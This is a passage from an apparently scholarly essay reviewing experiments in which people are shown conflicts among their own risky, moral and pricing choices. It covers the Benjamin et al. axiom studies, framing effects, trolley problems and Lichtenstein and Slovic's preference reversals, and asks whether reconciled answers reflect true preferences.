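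Intransitivity fell further, from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%, but part of this fall was automatic. Any ranking removes a cycle, even if a bored student ranks the options at random, and students had to break ties, in any order they liked. Their fresh choices on the second visit are a better sign of a lasting change. They began that visit with an average of 0.8 cycles out of a possible three, compared with 1.1 at the start of the first.

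The table gives the inconsistency rates for each axiom. Its second column shows how often students made their answers agree when they saw a conflict. The figures in that column are calculated from the revision counts that Benjamin and colleagues published in 2020.

| Axiom | Settled when shown | First visit, start | First visit, end | Second visit, start | Second visit, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
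| Irrelevance of background counterfactuals | 50% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Simple actions = state-contingent actions | 30% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Irrelevance of counterfactual choices | 49% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Shift from nodewise to pairwise | 38% | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Complete strategies = implied lotteries | 47% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | 48% | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
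| All six axioms | 46% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Some of the improvement wore off between visits, but students' rate of inconsistency was still lower at the start of the second visit (15.1%) than at the start of the first (22.4%). They were probably not remembering their old answers, because the rate also fell among the four in five who saw different amounts the second time. In 2020, Benjamin and colleagues took this as a sign that students had learned from the procedure. In the 2021 revision, they thought it more likely that students had learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies. That is less encouraging, because students who expect to be asked about mismatches have a reason to avoid them even if they haven't thought harder about the investments.

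A weak grasp of probability does not seem to explain many of the students' initial inconsistencies. A randomly chosen half of the students received some training in probability before they made their choices. They averaged 5.6 inconsistencies, compared with 6.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But there may have been little for the training to correct, since the questions used only probabilities of 25% and 50%.

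### The reasons they gave

| Reason | When they kept the conflict | When they changed an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The situations are different enough | 56.8% | Not offered |
| I made a mistake at first | Not offered | 45.7% |
| The questions changed what I want | Not offered | 38.4% |
| Some options are equally good to me | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| I don't know which options I prefer | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| I don't know or am confused | 3.8% | 1.0% |
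| I chose what I thought the experimenters wanted | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Other | 5.7% | 2.0% |

Most students who kept a conflict defended it, but about a quarter of the time they said some of the options were equally good to them, which is not a rejection of the axiom.

Benjamin and colleagues count the two most common reasons for changing an answer as endorsements of the axiom. This is reasonable when a student says she made a mistake, but less clearly so when she says the questions changed what she wants. She may have discovered a preference she already had, or formed a new one during an hour of hypothetical questions about money.

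Multiplying these shares by how often students settled or kept a conflict gives rough percentages of all conflict screens. In about 21% (0.46 × 0.457), the student made her answers agree and called the original a mistake. In about 28% (0.49 × 0.568), she kept both answers and said that the situations were different. This comparison exaggerates how much students resisted changing their answers, because a conflict that a student defended came up again later, while one that she had settled usually did not. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Benjamin and colleagues that nearly all the inconsistencies were mainly mistakes, unless changes of preference also count as corrected mistakes.

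Few students defended cycles. They refused to rank the plans in 160 of 591 cases. They said they felt like Ian Trantivi in only a fifth of those refusals, and in nearly half they said they did not know which option they preferred.

### The axiom whose violations did not decline

The exception was the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, whose violation rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. A student violates this axiom if, for example, she picks C when the choice between A and B is greyed out, but D when she has just turned down A herself. The paper's introduction calls this axiom by another one's name, but the results make clear which it was.

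Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the option she gave up may change how she sees the others. To someone who has passed up a sure $100,000, a sure $72,000 may feel like a loss, and she may prefer a gamble that could pay $108,000. If she stood by that reaction after thinking about it, her choices would not be a mistake. But their formal model of this idea predicted that people would take more risks after turning down A, whereas the revised choices moved towards caution about as often as towards risk. The explanation would work only if giving up a sure thing makes some people bolder and others more careful.

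The 2020 counts suggest a more mundane explanation, that students were resolving their conflicts over this axiom while new ones replaced them. When students saw a violation of the axiom, they made their answers agree 49% of the time, slightly more often than for the axioms as a whole. Those who kept the conflict were no more likely than usual to say that the situations were different (55.9%, against 56.8% overall).

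This can happen because most answers are used in more than one comparison. Suppose a student picks C both in the two-decision frame and in her whole plan, but prefers BDE to BCE when she sees them as a pair. She resolves that conflict by changing C to D in her whole plan, which now conflicts with her answer in the two-decision frame. If she does this late in the session, she may never see the new conflict. Revisions must have created conflicts for other axioms too, and those conflicts still became rarer overall, so this may not be the whole explanation. But it weakens the case that people reject this axiom on reflection.

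Students defended a different axiom most often. When they chose differently before and after knowing which decision they faced, they made their answers agree only 30% of the time, and 75% of those who kept the conflict said the situations were different. Violations of that axiom still fell from 12.3% to 6.1%, with about half of the fall coming between the visits and none during the second. An inconsistency rate depends on all of a person's answers, which can become more or less consistent for reasons unrelated to her opinion of a particular axiom. Her response to seeing a conflict is more direct evidence of that opinion, though there were only 163 conflicts for this axiom.

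### Whether the two visits led to the same answers

Students' answers on the two visits agreed 68.1% of the time for first answers and 72.2% for final answers. Random answers would have agreed 49.2% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues used this comparison to check whether students who found conflicts embarrassing were settling them by picking either answer, without getting closer to what they wanted. They reasoned that if students were doing this, the final answers would agree no more often than the first ones.

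The rise is too large to be a fluke, but it is small. A fairer comparison uses only the students who saw the same amounts on both visits, since anyone may reasonably choose differently when the amounts change. For them, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to full agreement:

(77.7 − 72.5) ÷ (100 − 72.5) = 5.2 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 19%.

More than a fifth of the students' final answers still depended on the day they answered. The evidence for convergence also comes mainly from the three frames with pairs of plans. Agreement on the whole plan rose only from 43.6% to 44.1%. However, each student made only one such choice per visit, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

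Students' choices could also have become more stable because they applied the same simple rule on both visits, such as always taking the plan with the higher average payoff. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this in 109 students who had seen the tree the right way up on one visit and upside down on the other. In their final answers, 6% chose the plan with the higher average in all 68 choices and 19% in at least 60. About four in five did not fit any of the rules tested, even loosely, so simple rules probably account for only part of the convergence.

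### No frame reveals the final answer

Benjamin and colleagues use the term "revelatory frame", from the legal scholar Jacob Goldin, for a frame in which people's first answers already match the answers they would later settle on. A financial adviser who knew of one could ask her questions in that frame and would not need to confront clients with their inconsistent choices. Simple frames are the natural candidates because they leave less room for confusion.

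The students leaned towards the riskier plan, whichever frame it came from, rather than towards their answers in the simpler frames. In conflicts between two-stage and one-stage lotteries, when the two-stage answer was riskier, they settled on it 33% of the time and on the one-stage answer 16% of the time. When the one-stage answer was riskier, they settled on it 25% of the time and on the two-stage answer 20% of the time. The same was true of conflicts between a decision shown alone and the same decision on the tree.

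Overall, when students resolved a conflict between their choices in two-stage and one-stage lotteries, they kept the two-stage answer about 58% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that their original two-stage answers were arithmetic errors. A student who had failed to multiply the odds in the two-stage version should switch to the answer she gave when the odds were already multiplied.

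The whole-plan frame came closest to being revelatory. Students leaned towards the answer they had given in that frame even when it was the safer one, but only by about one percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. In 2020, Benjamin and colleagues also named the two-stage lotteries as a candidate for later testing. By 2021 they had concluded that none of the seven frames was revelatory.

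The lean towards risk need not mean that reconsidering made students bolder. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which a student takes the safer of two plans when

x + ε ≥ κ.

Here x is the logarithm of her aversion to risk, ε is a random error that differs from question to question, and κ is the value of x at which she would find the two plans equally good. They estimated that most of the students were tolerant enough of risk to prefer the riskier plan at every set of amounts in the analysis. Such a student chooses the safer plan only by error, so she will seem more tolerant of risk as her errors become smaller. By their estimate, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two visits, while average aversion to risk did not clearly change. But the model assumes that everyone's true preferences follow expected utility and counts any departure as error, so the estimates cannot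 show whether the departures really were errors.

### What the design leaves open

The most obvious weakness is that no choice had any consequences, so students lost nothing by answering carelessly or going along with a hint. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that gambles for the small sums an experimenter can pay mainly measure how people feel about losses, not how much risk they would accept in a retirement fund.

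The screen also contained two hints. Benjamin and colleagues later noticed that the word "but", between the descriptions of the two choices, suggests that the student has made an error, and they recommend "and" for future experiments. The labels were the other hint, because a plan kept the same letters in every frame. Without looking at the odds, a student could see that she had picked BDF once and BDE once. She might then make the letters match and appear to have accepted an axiom she never considered.

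One proposed test is to give the same option different labels in different frames, or to give two different options the same label. Students who still made the labels match when the options differed would be following the labels rather than their preferences. Another proposed test is to offer people the chance to change a revised answer back to the original. Those who had revised it to correct a mistake should refuse, while those who had only been agreeable might accept.

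It is also unclear where the process would end. The students still had conflicts after working through them four times over the two visits. With more rounds, they might have resolved more of them or stopped making progress.

They also didn't compare the revised answers with any real decision. They assume that these answers are closer to people's reflective preferences. One could test this by checking whether people's later investments resemble their revised answers more than their original answers, but with undergraduates an experimenter might have to wait years for the first investment.

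## Medical, moral and pricing choices shown in both versions

Benjamin and colleagues collected each student's own answers, found the conflicts in them and asked the student how to resolve them. Few researchers who study medical, moral or pricing choices have done all three. Some showed both versions of a problem to people who had answered neither. Others asked people whether the two versions deserved the same answer, but not which answer they would keep. The most persistent challenges to people's inconsistent answers came in interviews about the price of a bet, but only eleven people went through them.

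### Survival and mortality on the same page

How a doctor words the odds of a treatment can affect what a patient chooses. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave people figures on surgery and radiation therapy and asked which they would want. In all three populations they tested, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying. Each person read only one wording, so the study could not show whether anyone's own choices were inconsistent.

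Two later experiments added a group who read both wordings. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky did this with medical treatments in 1988, and Druckman, in *Evaluating framing effects* (2001), did it with the disease problem. Both times, that group's choices fell between those of the two groups that read only one wording.

It is tempting to read the middle result as what people want once they have the whole picture, but the percentages cannot show that. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme in the lives-saved frame and 22% in the other. Imagine that 47% choose it when they read both. If nobody reacts to the wording in the unusual direction, then out of every 100 people, 22 want the sure programme however it is described, 28 want the gamble however it is described, and 50 go along with the wording. For the total to reach 47, 25 of those 50 must choose the sure programme when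 they see both descriptions. That could happen in several ways:

- Half of the 50 realise that they are cautious about lives, and the other half realise that they are not.
- All 50 are torn and pick at random.
- All 50 follow whichever sentence made the stronger impression, which is the one about survivors for half of them and the one about deaths for the rest.

Only in the first case has anyone resolved anything, yet all three produce 47%.

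Druckman treats the choices of people who read both wordings as a baseline of preferences unaffected by either frame, and proposes measuring each frame's strength against it. In the invented example, each wording moves 25 people in 100 away from the baseline. Comparing each wording with the baseline is more informative than measuring the gap between the two wordings, which could come mostly from one of them. But people who read both wordings are exposed to both influences, so the baseline is neutral only if the two cancel out.

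Showing both wordings may also help because one of them is confusing. Macchi and Zulato, in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the 1982 experiment because they suspected that the cumulative mortality figures misled people. Suppose a leaflet says that out of 100 patients, 10 die during treatment, 30 within a year and 65 within five years. Each figure includes the earlier deaths, but a hurried reader may add all three and get 105. The matching survival figures (90, 70 and 35) are easier to picture as one shrinking group. A reader who has both sets can catch her error, and her choice may then change because she has understood the numbers, not because she has settled a conflict between her preferences.

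The disease problem may have a similar weakness. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people and found that the usual effect can grow, vanish or reverse, depending on whether the options come with only positive information ("200 people will be saved"), only negative information ("400 people will not be saved") or both. Some of the effect may therefore come from the half of the facts that each description leaves out. If so, someone who changes her mind after reading the other half is responding to information she had not taken in.

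### Whether the two versions deserve the same answer

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems on a computer, 18 problems in all, and never presented the two members of a pair one after the other. She then showed the students both members of each pair and asked whether they should treat the two situations the same way or differently.

| Problem | What differs between the versions | Answered differently | Said the versions should be treated differently |
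|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Lives saved or lives lost | 65% | 10% |
| Petrol | A surcharge for credit or a discount for cash | 23% | 0% |
| Cheesecake too rich to finish | Bought or free | 39% | 23% |
| Restaurant wine | A $5 mark-up or a $5 fee for bringing a bottle | 58% | 36% |
| Late appetiser | The waiter forgot it or the kitchen is busy | 80% | 36% |
| Driving to save $5 | On a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
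| Beer on the beach | From a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
| Tennis with a painful elbow | Having paid $300 for a club or not | 77% | 73% |
| Old wine | Selling a bottle or buying one | 77% | 80% |

Frisch calls it a "true framing effect" when a person answers two versions differently but thinks they should be treated alike, and a "pseudo framing effect" when the person thinks the different answers are justified.

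The disease problem is the clearest true framing effect in the table. About 20 of the 31 students answered its two versions differently, but only about three thought they should, so at least about 17 gave different answers to what they themselves considered one question. Some of these differences may have been small, since students answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and could easily have put a 4 the first time and a 5 the second. The petrol problem gives an idea of how common such small changes were, because 23% of the students answered its two versions differently even though the wording had no systematic effect.

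In the problems about the old wine and the painful elbow, most students answered the two versions differently, and most thought it was right to do so. They expected to play more tennis if they had paid $300 to join the club, although economists would say the money is gone whether they play or not. Showing these students their two answers would probably not have led many of them to change either one.

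The beer problem is less clear. Frisch counts it as a pseudo framing effect because 55% of the students answered the two versions differently and 60% said the versions should be treated differently. But the overlap between these groups could be as small as 15% of the students (55 + 60 − 100), so as many as 40% could have answered differently while believing that they should not. Resolving this would require a count of the students who did both.

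The wine and disease problems both involve gains and losses, yet students defended giving different answers to one and not to the other. Frisch found no evidence that the type of problem predicted which differences people would defend. She did not ask the students to pick one of their two answers, and she left to later research the question of which way of looking at a problem reveals a person's true preference.

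In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that people were typically puzzled to learn that they had given conflicting answers to the disease problem. After rereading the problem, they still wanted the sure programme when they thought of lives saved and the gamble when they thought of lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to agree. Kahneman and Tversky compared these conflicting preferences to an optical illusion, which persists even after a person learns that it is one.

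Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people reacted this way, so their account is an informal observation, but it fits Frisch's figures. Their respondents were in a different state of mind from most of the Cornell students who kept conflicting answers and said that the two situations were different enough, because they had no such defence. If an experimenter requires someone in this position to choose, the new answer may be no more settled than the first two.

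### Asking philosophers to imagine other descriptions

People might do better if they looked for the other wording before they answered. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on philosophers, who ought to be good at it, and on a comparison group. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to think of arguments for and against their first reaction, to consider how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case", and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question.

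Everyone answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. On the first problem they saw, philosophers were at least as sensitive to the wording as the other participants.

| | Chose the gamble when reading of lives saved | Chose the gamble when reading of deaths |
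|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The instruction to reflect made no detectable difference, even though people who received it spent a median of 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the rest. Familiarity with framing effects, which 62% of the philosophers reported, did not help either, nor did expertise in them, which 13% claimed. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not check whether anyone followed the instruction. A philosopher could spend a minute on the ethics of gambling with lives without noticing that saving 200 of 800 people means 600 die.

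The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such answers may be rational. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure programme is better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording would then have affected choices just as strongly in the second problem. It affected them less, with choices closer to an even split whichever wording came second.

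That shift suggests people were trying to be consistent without being asked. Someone who has just chosen the sure option to save lives may feel bound to choose it again when the next problem is worded in terms of deaths, while someone who sees the problems in the opposite order may feel bound to gamble again. If so, the answer people carry over depends on which wording they read first.

The same participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several from a runaway boxcar. In one version, a switch diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

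When people judged diverting first, 24% gave pushing the same rating. When they judged pushing first, 45% gave the two the same rating. Most of the change was in the ratings of diverting, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Pushing averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People who began with pushing, the more disturbing case, extended their disapproval to diverting, but beginning with diverting hardly made people more lenient about pushing.

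Reflection did affect the trolley judgments in one way, by making people less likely to rate their two cases the same. Only 39% of those told to reflect did so, compared with 54% of the others. An experimenter who treated matching answers as a sign of careful thought would have concluded that reflection made people's judgment worse.

People who want to justify such distinctions can appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Under the doctrine, pushing and dropping are equally wrong. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had judged pushing accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had judged dropping. The philosophers leaned the same way (63% and 57%), but that difference could be due to chance. The non-philosophers who judged pushing may have disliked the physical contact and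 adopted the most readily available principle that would explain their reaction. This matters for experiments in which people endorse a principle and then see that they have broken it, because some of the principle's appeal may come from the case they have just been thinking about.

### Putting two trolley problems into one

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, combined two trolley problems in a single scene. Two boxcars run loose at once, and there is time to pull only one switch. The first switch drops a man in front of one boxcar, which kills him and saves five people. The second diverts the other boxcar, which kills one person and saves three. The third option is to pull neither switch.

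Each option fits a different principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives, while doing nothing is consistent with a ban on causing harm. Diverting fits the doctrine of double effect, because the death on the side track is not what saves the three.

In the first experiment, 300 people recruited online saw either one of the problems alone or the combined scene.

| | When it was the only action on offer | In the combined scene |
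|---|---|---|
| Drop one person to save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, killing one to save three | 75.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | 59% (dropping) or 24.5% (diverting) | 37% |

Diverting went from being much more acceptable than dropping to being the least popular option. Barak-Corren and colleagues found the same pattern in two more samples, totalling 510 people after exclusions. In those samples, they also asked people who saw the combined scene what they would do if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing rather than kill anyone, 37 switched to dropping the man, which would save five lives, and 20 to diverting the boxcar.

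In a third experiment, people rated how moral each action would be. Those who saw only one problem rated diverting 6.0 out of 10 on average and dropping 5.0. Those who compared the two reversed this order, but favoured dropping by only 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5.

No participant in these experiments saw a conflict between their own answers, because each person saw either one problem or the combined scene. But if the groups were alike, at least 34.5% of people (75.5 minus 41) would divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man. These people prefer diverting to doing nothing, and doing nothing to dropping the man, so they should divert in the combined scene. Only 18% of those shown that scene did, so at least 16% made a choice inconsistent with how they would have answered the separate problems.

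Those people may not have made a mistake either time. In the combined scene, someone who diverts the boxcar lets five people die whom she could have saved. That isn't so when diverting is the only action available, and a person could think this difference changes what she ought to do.

Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparing two cases makes people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, whereas most people cannot explain why diverting is better than dropping. But people can believe a principle they find hard to state. About 60% of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample, who had probably met the doctrine of double effect before, accepted it. Seeing the combined scene may therefore lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as asking them to write down their reasons sometimes does.

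Choices about money can also change when people compare options. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe earlier research in which one job paid $75,000 to everyone with similar credentials, and another paid the applicant $85,000 but her peers $95,000. People who considered one offer at a time tended to rate the job with equal salaries higher. When they saw both offers together, they tended to choose the job that paid them more. The applicant's reaction to the $85,000 job on its own is evidence about how she will feel in it, even though the side-by-side choice looks better informed. Once she takes that job, she will work with colleagues who earn more, and the other offer will be gone.

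People usually demand a higher rate of return for postponing a small payment than a large one. Someone might want $15 in a year to give up $10 today, but only $1,200 to give up $1,000. She is asking for 50% in the first case and 20% in the second, though this is hard to see from the dollar amounts. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* (2022) reports that the gap narrows when the amounts appear as percentages. Seeing the mismatch doesn't settle which rate she should change, and she may want to keep both, since an extra $5 is hardly worth the trouble of remembering a debt for a year.

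### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people for the same preference in two ways. Participants first chose between two bets and later put a price on each. One pair looked like this:

- The likely bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

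The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the long shot.

| Experiment | Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets (173 people) | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets (66 people) | 27.1% | 12.7% |
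| Selling prices, real bets (14 people) | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that random slips could not explain these figures. Their explanation is that a person setting a price starts with the prize and adjusts it down for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. This inflates the price of a long shot much more than the price of a bet that nearly always pays. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds.

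The participants who played for real money made every choice and set every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Afterwards, the experimenter interviewed the 11 of the 14 who had shown the expected reversal, explained the inconsistency and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how someone could exploit their answers to take their money, and two refused to change anything.

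The demonstration was a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person with a loss. A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released shows how it worked on one male student. The interview, which took place in May 1968 according to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, concerned a long shot that he had priced at 550 points and a likely bet that he had priced at 400. He had chosen the likely bet all three times. Lichtenstein took him through these trades:

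1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, which is what he said it was worth.
2. He swaps it for the likely bet, which he said he would rather play.
3. He sells her the likely bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

She now has both bets again and 149 of his points, and can repeat the process as long as he stands by his answers.

The student saw during the second trade that his answers were inconsistent. He considered lowering his price for the long shot, but he would have had to go below 400 to remove the conflict. He objected that this would be "just to make myself look rational", because he would not really sell the bet for so little. He then considered choosing the long shot instead, but admitted that he would be happier playing the other bet. He ended the interview without deciding on a change. Like the people Kahneman and Tversky described, he accepted that he had to change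 something but was not willing to give up any of his answers.

His prices look harder to defend than his choice. The long shot was worth 385 points on average, far less than the 550 he asked for. He had set his price at about a third of the 1,600-point prize, ignoring the 150 points he would probably lose. He priced the likely bet at 400 points, the most he could win from it. In the published excerpt, Lichtenstein told him that his answers conflicted and that she could profit from them, but she did not go through this arithmetic or explain how he might have arrived at a bad price. Such an explanation might have given him a reason to change one answer rather than the other.

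The interviews also put people under more pressure than any of the later experiments. Lichtenstein told the student that she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him. The interviewers became more directive the longer a participant held out, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have done so to end the conversation. Lichtenstein and Slovic do not report whether the nine changed their prices or their choices, so it is unclear whether the nine agreed on which answer was mistaken.

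A money pump also works only on someone who keeps trading. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the reversals irrational, because rough methods of judgment save effort and the world is seldom set up to exploit them. One participant defended his answers similarly. He said he had used different models for choosing and for pricing, that neither was really accurate but both were good enough for betting, and that he "wouldn't change them."

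## Whether the reconciled answer is the person's reflective preference

When a person changes an answer after seeing that it conflicts with another she gave, she shows which answer she prefers at the end of the experiment. Most experimenters want to conclude that her new answer is also closer to her reflective preference, but that stronger conclusion needs an argument.

### From understanding to preference

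Benjamin and colleagues assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer than their first ones to what they would choose under ideal conditions, with full deliberation and no cognitive error. Philosophers such as Peter Railton have held that what a person would want under such conditions bears on what is good for her. Benjamin and colleagues also cite the economist Douglas Bernheim, who calls choices that deserve to guide policy "decisions that merit deference." Dietrich and colleagues explain that Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had earlier proposed ignoring any choice a person made while misperceiving her options.

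The argument has three premises:

- A person who sees the conflict between her answers understands more about the choice than she did before.
- Her better understanding changes her answer, and nothing else in the procedure does.
- An answer that she gives with more understanding and fewer errors is a better guide to what she wants.

The argument works well when there is a right answer to find. In an experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi offered people the same investment in two forms, such as $24 in 15 days, or $10 invested for 15 days at 6% interest a day. With daily compounding, the second is worth

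$10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ $23.97.

Someone who would pay much less for the second form has almost certainly misjudged how fast the money grows. If she sees the sum and raises her price, her new price is better by a standard she already accepts, since she wants more money. The Allais choices and the disease problem have no such standard, so each premise needs a closer look.

### Whether people understand more

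A person who had not noticed that the two versions of the disease problem state the same facts can learn this by seeing them together. It is less clear what she learns from seeing that she has broken an axiom. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left conflicts over the more complex axioms unresolved, even when one lottery was plainly better.

She may also accept an axiom without understanding the choice any better. Dietrich and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Broome, who distinguishes a requirement of rationality from the reasoning by which someone comes to satisfy it. A requirement concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, for example that nobody should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Believing in this requirement does not give her reasoning that seems right to her and favors one of the three preferences over another. She could make her answers agree because experts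 say that rational people are consistent, and still know no more about which gamble she wanted.

Experimenters can explain an axiom more fully by applying it to the person's own choices or, like Benjamin and colleagues, by dividing it into steps that are easy to judge. But Slovic and Tversky noted in 1974 that the more an experimenter does to make people understand an axiom and its appeal, the more pressure people feel to accept it. A fuller explanation therefore gives us more reason to think people understand the axiom, but makes it harder to show that understanding alone changed their answers.

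### What else can change an answer

Four other influences could produce the same change, and each needs its own check.

| Possible influence | Checks that help to detect it |
|---|---|
| Guessing what the experimenter wants | Control rules, placebo reconsiderations, and arguments for both sides |
| Disliking to look inconsistent | Comparing reconciled answers from separate visits |
| Finding the options equally good | Letting people say so, and adding a small bonus to the option they gave up |
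| Being tired or bored | Comparing early and late revisions, and varying which response takes less effort |

Experimenters can also ask people whether they were trying to please them. The Cornell students seldom said they were, but Benjamin and colleagues rightly give these reports little weight, since people may not notice that they are complying or may not admit it.

A person who dislikes looking inconsistent may change an answer even when she knows the experimenter has no opinion. The slight rise in agreement between the Cornell students' two visits is some evidence that they were not just picking either answer to make a pair match. A fixed habit, such as always keeping the answer at the top of the screen, could also produce agreement, but Benjamin and colleagues guarded against this by randomising which answer appeared there.

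People who find two options equally good lose nothing by making their answers match, so their reconciled answers are weak evidence of what they want. Asking people whether they are indifferent helps, but some will call two options equal when they are merely unsure. A more direct test is to add a small bonus to the option a person has just given up. If an extra dollar on a gamble is enough to make them switch back, they had little preference between the two options.

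Tiredness could push people toward either resolving a conflict or defending it, depending on which takes less effort on the screen they see. The Cornell students answered fewer questions if they defended a conflict than if they resolved it, so a tired student could save effort by defending it, at least until it came up again. For the group that came twice, the survey took an average of 64 minutes on the first visit and 53 on the second. Among the few students who wrote their own reason for refusing to rank the plans, most complained of being tired or said that the task was too hard. In that experiment, fatigue may have kept some students from making corrections rather than led them to make false ones.

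### When more reflection makes an answer worse

Even if a person's answer changes only because she understands more, her new answer could be further from her reflective preference. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this by citing the economic theory of the second best (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956). Under this theory, when several conditions for the best outcome fail, meeting one more of them can make the outcome worse.

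An investor might overestimate how often share prices crash and underestimate how badly she would take a crash. The first error makes her too cautious and the second makes her too bold, so together they may leave her with about the right investments. If an adviser corrects only the first error, she will buy more shares and end up further from what she would choose if she made neither.

Benjamin and colleagues reply that they took students through several rounds of reconsideration and saw no sign that choices moved one way and then back within a session. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the first correction was harmful, people might have reversed it once they corrected the other error. But every round used the same kind of comparison. If the students misjudged how it feels to live on $52,000 a year, comparing more lottery diagrams might not have revealed the mistake.

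### Preferences that people form when asked

The argument also assumes that people already have a preference for the reconciled answer to get closer to. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready preference and form one when asked, in a way that depends on the question. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade took the same view in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), where they compared measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bettors fit this description, since they chose between bets in one way and priced them in another.

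Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss another example, from an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for those sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

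If people form their preferences in response to questions, a person who sees her two answers side by side may be forming a new preference rather than discovering one she already had. Cornell students who said that the questions had changed what they wanted may have done this, although Benjamin and colleagues take such replies to mean that the students now understood their preferences better.

One reply is that people can form a preference well or badly. Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed a "building code" for preference measurement, under which researchers judge an answer partly by the process that led to it. A person who has seen a choice in two frames and noticed that her answers differ has probably followed a better process than someone who saw only one frame. Her reconciled answer could then deserve more weight, even though the preference did not exist beforehand.

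This reply saves part of the argument but weakens its conclusion. The experimenter can still say that the person reached her answer in a good way, but not that it is what she wanted all along. Another good process might have led her to a different answer. The experimenter also can't say that her first answer failed to get her what she wanted, because there may have been no fact yet about which option she wanted.

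### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues make a related criticism of "preference purification", in which economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and use the result to judge what is good for her. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences through inattention, poor memory and weak self-control. They object that nobody has described a mental process that would give the agent consistent preferences, and cite Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

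They illustrate the problem with an imaginary customer called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If those facts settle which is better for him, he can ignore the display. But they may not, because there may be no formula for weighing enjoyment against health. In that case SuperReasoner has no reason to prefer either. He still feels drawn to the more prominent one, and he makes no error if he takes it.

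Even if a rational person must have a fixed preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner could simply adopt one arbitrarily. We would learn nothing about Joe from a preference that SuperReasoner had made up.

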